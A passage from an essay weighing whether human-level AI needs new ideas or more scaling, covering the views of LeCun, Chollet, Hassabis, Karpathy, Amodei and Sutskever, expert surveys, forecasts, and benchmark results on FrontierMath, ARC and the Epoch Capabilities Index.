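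The calculation shows that video could supply plenty of data, but not that sight is necessary, because people blind from birth grow up as intelligent as anyone else. Most of the video data is also repetitive, though LeCun replies that repetition is what lets a system learn to predict. He does not think present hardware is enough. In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he said computers were still far from the brain's computing power, and much further from its efficiency, and that catching up might take a couple of decades.

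François Chollet, who designed the ARC tests, gives a precise account of what is missing. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, given what it already knows and how much experience it gets. By this definition, a program that reaches a high score after millions of examples may show very little intelligence. The slogan of ARC Prize, which he helped found in 2024, was "New ideas are needed". The contest rewarded efficient methods over large budgets by making entrants run their programs on a few modest graphics cards, on the assumption that good ideas, at least for puzzles, do not need the largest machines.

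Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, thinks human-level AI will probably require both more scaling and new ideas. At an event held by the news company Axios in December 2025, he said that developers must push scaling to the maximum because it will be at least a key component of the final system and might be all of it. He guessed, however, that one or two more breakthroughs would be necessary. He has described DeepMind's effort as roughly half scaling and half innovation.

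In October 2025 Andrej Karpathy told Patel that human-level AI was about a decade away. He listed several shortcomings of AI agents, including that they do not remember what someone tells them. He compared reinforcement learning to sucking supervision through a straw, because a long attempt yields only one score. He expected progress to keep requiring better methods, more data and more compute together, as it had when he improved the 1989 digit network, and he did not think any single ingredient was holding the field back.

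Karpathy also thinks that most of a large model's weights store facts, and he guesses that a "cognitive core" that could reason and look things up might need only about a billion parameters. By the 2N rule, a 1 MIPS computer would take 33 minutes to produce each token from such a model, and a Cray-1 about 12 seconds. If he is right, the Cray-1, a 1976 supercomputer, was nearly fast enough to run the reasoning part of human-level AI, though its memory was more than a hundred times too small.

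### The case for carrying on

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, holds the opposite view most firmly. In a February 2026 interview with Patel, he described a document he wrote in 2017, "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". In it he argued that clever techniques matter little compared with the amount of compute, the amount and breadth of the data, the length of training, an objective that can keep scaling, and numerical stability. He thought reinforcement learning was now following the same pattern as pre-training. He gave about a 90 per cent chance that a data centre would hold the equivalent of a country of geniuses within ten years, and his hunch was one to three years.

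Amodei responds to the point about generalisation by comparing reinforcement learning with the early history of language models. The first models learned from a narrow range of text and generalised badly, and later ones improved when developers trained them on much of the web. He expects reinforcement learning to improve in the same way as its tasks become more varied. He also thinks it is a mistake to compare pre-training with one person's education. A network starts from nothing, he argues, so pre-training has to do some of the work that evolution did for people, and that takes more data. Sutskever told Patel that he also saw some similarity between pre-training and evolution, but that evolution might have an edge. They disagree about whether a network with broad enough training eventually learns a new job from as little experience as a person needs, which one could in principle find out.

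In a Dwarkesh Podcast episode after the Sutton interview, Dwarkesh Patel took a position between the two. He compared pre-training to fossil fuels, which will run out but were not a dead end for civilisation. He expects language models to reach human-level AI first and then build successors on Sutton's principles, so he agrees with Sutton about the final design but not about who will find it.

By late 2026 some people thought that most of the progress needed for human-level AI had already been made. The Straits Times' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra* quotes Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, as saying that it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is the industry's usual name for human-level AI. In November Zvi, in *AI #193*, quoted Anthropic's filing for its stock-market listing, in which the company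 warned that it might "imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. A week later, *AI #194* reported that many people had shortened their forecasts after a study of how much AI was speeding up AI research. Both companies gain if people believe they are close to human-level AI, although false claims in a listing document are expensive.

### What the surveys asked

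The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scholarly society, published a report by its presidential panel in March 2025. The panel surveyed 475 people, about two-thirds of them academics, and asked how likely it was that "scaling up current AI approaches" would yield AGI. Of those who answered, 76 per cent chose "unlikely" or "very unlikely".

This survey is the best evidence that many researchers still share the founders' view that human-level AI needs new ideas, but its wording is open to interpretation. It came before most models that use reinforcement learning to reason, and respondents may not have counted that method as a current approach. It also did not ask which idea was missing or whether computers were fast enough. In the 2012–13 survey by Müller and Bostrom, by contrast, only a third of respondents picked completely unknown methods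 as a likely contributor.

In April and May 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which compares experts' forecasts with those of people who have a record of accurate prediction, asked its panel how likely it was that most panellists would agree that AGI existed before 2100, and in what year if so. It defined AGI as AI that is better than a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median answer was an 80 per cent chance, with a median year of 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the best forecasters. Together, these answers imply that the experts saw roughly a 40 per cent chance by 2050. The institute warned that recent benchmark results suggested the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

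| Who | Date of forecast | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei | February 2026 | 90% within ten years, perhaps one to three years |
| Hassabis | January 2026 | About 50% by 2030 |
| Karpathy | October 2025 | About ten years |
| Sutskever | November 2025 | 5 to 20 years |
| Best forecasters on the panel | April–May 2026 | Median 2047, if before 2100 |
| Experts on the panel | April–May 2026 | Median 2050, if before 2100 |

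These people do not all mean the same thing by human-level AI. Sutskever, for instance, means something like a brilliant 15-year-old who could learn any job but does not yet know one. Still, three people who say ideas are missing give earlier dates than the panel. McCarthy had said that a missing idea makes the date unpredictable, and his own range was five to 500 years. Sutskever's longest estimate is only four times his shortest. He and the others can be more definite because the abilities they want already exist in a weak form and they have seen several ideas appear since 2012.

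### Barriers that fell

Some predictions about what language models could never do have failed. In January 2022 LeCun told Fridman that no text explains that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, so even a "GPT-5000" would never learn it. Chatbots got this right within about a year. In October 2025 Karpathy complained that coding agents were of little use for unusual programs. In February 2026 he wrote that they had basically started working in December.

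Mathematics provides the clearest numbers. FrontierMath is a collection of unpublished problems, made for Epoch AI, whose answers a computer can check. After seeing some of the hardest in 2024, the mathematician Terence Tao said he thought they would "resist AIs for several years at least". Epoch then added a harder Tier 4 of research-level problems. When it launched in July 2025, the best score on its 50 problems was about 5 per cent. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra solved 42 of a corrected set of 43, or 97.6 per cent, and later solved the last problem that no AI had solved. QbitAI, a Chinese news site, reported the result as the fall of the last high wall of AI mathematics, and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

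The two scores come from different versions of the test. Epoch's revision dealt with errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems, and a program that solved a faulty problem correctly might have got no credit. If the same share of Tier 4 was faulty, 29 of the original 50 problems were sound, and the 2025 models may have solved up to about 9 per cent of those. The rise is very large either way. OpenAI also paid for much of FrontierMath and has seen many of the problems, so its models could have been trained on the answers. That would not explain new theorems, however, and thezvi wrote in late November that proofs from AI systems were still coming "fast and furious", by then from Google as well.

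The Epoch Capabilities Index covers more ground, since it combines the results of many tests into one scale.

| Model | Date | Index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 |

The best score on the index rose by 16.5 points in the 21 months from GPT-4 to o1, and by 24.7 points in the next 21 months. Progress had therefore not begun to peter out ten months after Sutskever's interview. He had said only that current methods would go "some distance", and he expected several companies to have very similar systems when progress stalled. Zvi reported in *AI #195* in November that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on the index. This is the similarity Sutskever expected, but progress has not stalled so far. The index also cannot address his main complaint, that test scores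 run ahead of usefulness, because it is made of tests.

### Barriers that remain

The weights of the leading public models still do not change as people use them. Developers work around this with notes, files and longer inputs, and on ARC-AGI-3 a better way of carrying notes forward raised one model's score by 36 points. These workarounds work for many jobs, and Amodei thinks they may be enough. They are less convincing for a job that takes a person months to learn, because the system has to reread its notes every time instead of absorbing them.

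No trained system learns a broad skill from as little data as a person does. By Chollet's definition of intelligence, this is the central failure, and higher scores on existing tests don't fix it. Using a skill after training has become much cheaper. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-1, Chollet's first set of puzzles, using 172 times as much compute as a run that scored 75.7. By 2026 ARC Prize had verified a score of 98 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at 52 cents a puzzle. But that is the price of solving a puzzle after training, while Chollet's definition concerns how much data a system needs to learn to solve it.

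The third barrier is reliability. In *AI #197*, Zvi found that GPT-6.2 Astra had gained intelligence but had taken "steps back on many forms of usefulness", the kind of mismatch Sutskever described. Slow adoption could also explain the small economic effects that puzzled Sutskever, since it would hide the value of even a reliable system. Some large companies have hardly begun to use these systems, and one commentator Zvi quoted in November still occasionally met very large American firms with no coding agents.

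### Is reinforcement learning an idea or more scaling?

The systems that broke these barriers used reinforcement learning as well as pre-training, so judging either side depends on whether reinforcement learning counts as a new idea or as more scaling. Chollet counts it as a new idea. When o3 did well in 2024, he wrote that nobody could have got the result by giving GPT-4 more compute, and concluded that "further progress is about new ideas". Amodei counts it as one more objective to scale. Sutskever found the question ambiguous. He would not call reinforcement learning scaling, and preferred to ask whether developers had found the most productive use of their compute.

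OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, provides a partial test of what the same increase in compute would have achieved under the old method. It had roughly ten times GPT-4's pre-training compute and no reinforcement learning on reasoning. On an American school mathematics contest it scored 36.7 per cent, while o3-mini, a smaller model with such training, scored 87.3 per cent. On a test of short factual questions, GPT-4.5 scored 62.5 per cent and o3-mini 15 per cent. Chollet was right that developers had to change the method, since reinforcement learning gave an ability that a tenfold increase in pre-training compute did not, though only for the kind of problem it trained on.

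It was hardly a discovery on McCarthy's scale, though. Minsky's maze machine had already learned from rewards in 1951. The difference was that a pre-trained network sometimes got the answer right by itself. If a network solves a problem once in a hundred attempts, a thousand attempts give it about ten successes to learn from. If it solves the problem once in a billion, a thousand attempts almost certainly give none, and it learns nothing from rewards. Friedberg's random programs had failed for this reason. The old idea became useful only after developers had spent a great deal of compute on pre-training, and by then they could scale it up as they had scaled pre-training.

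Because of this, either side can claim almost any success. Those who want new ideas can call every change of method an idea, and those who believe in scaling can say that the change only opened a new way to use compute. Continual learning may be a fairer test, because the two sides have said in advance what they expect. In August 2026 Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* reported a rumour that Sutskever's first model would update its weights while reading a document. The newspaper had no confirmation, and no public release appears to have followed by the end of November. If a system learned a new job by updating its weights in this way, where models with fixed weights and long notes had failed, that would be strong evidence for Sutton and Sutskever. Amodei will have been right that no large idea was missing if notes and longer inputs prove sufficient first.
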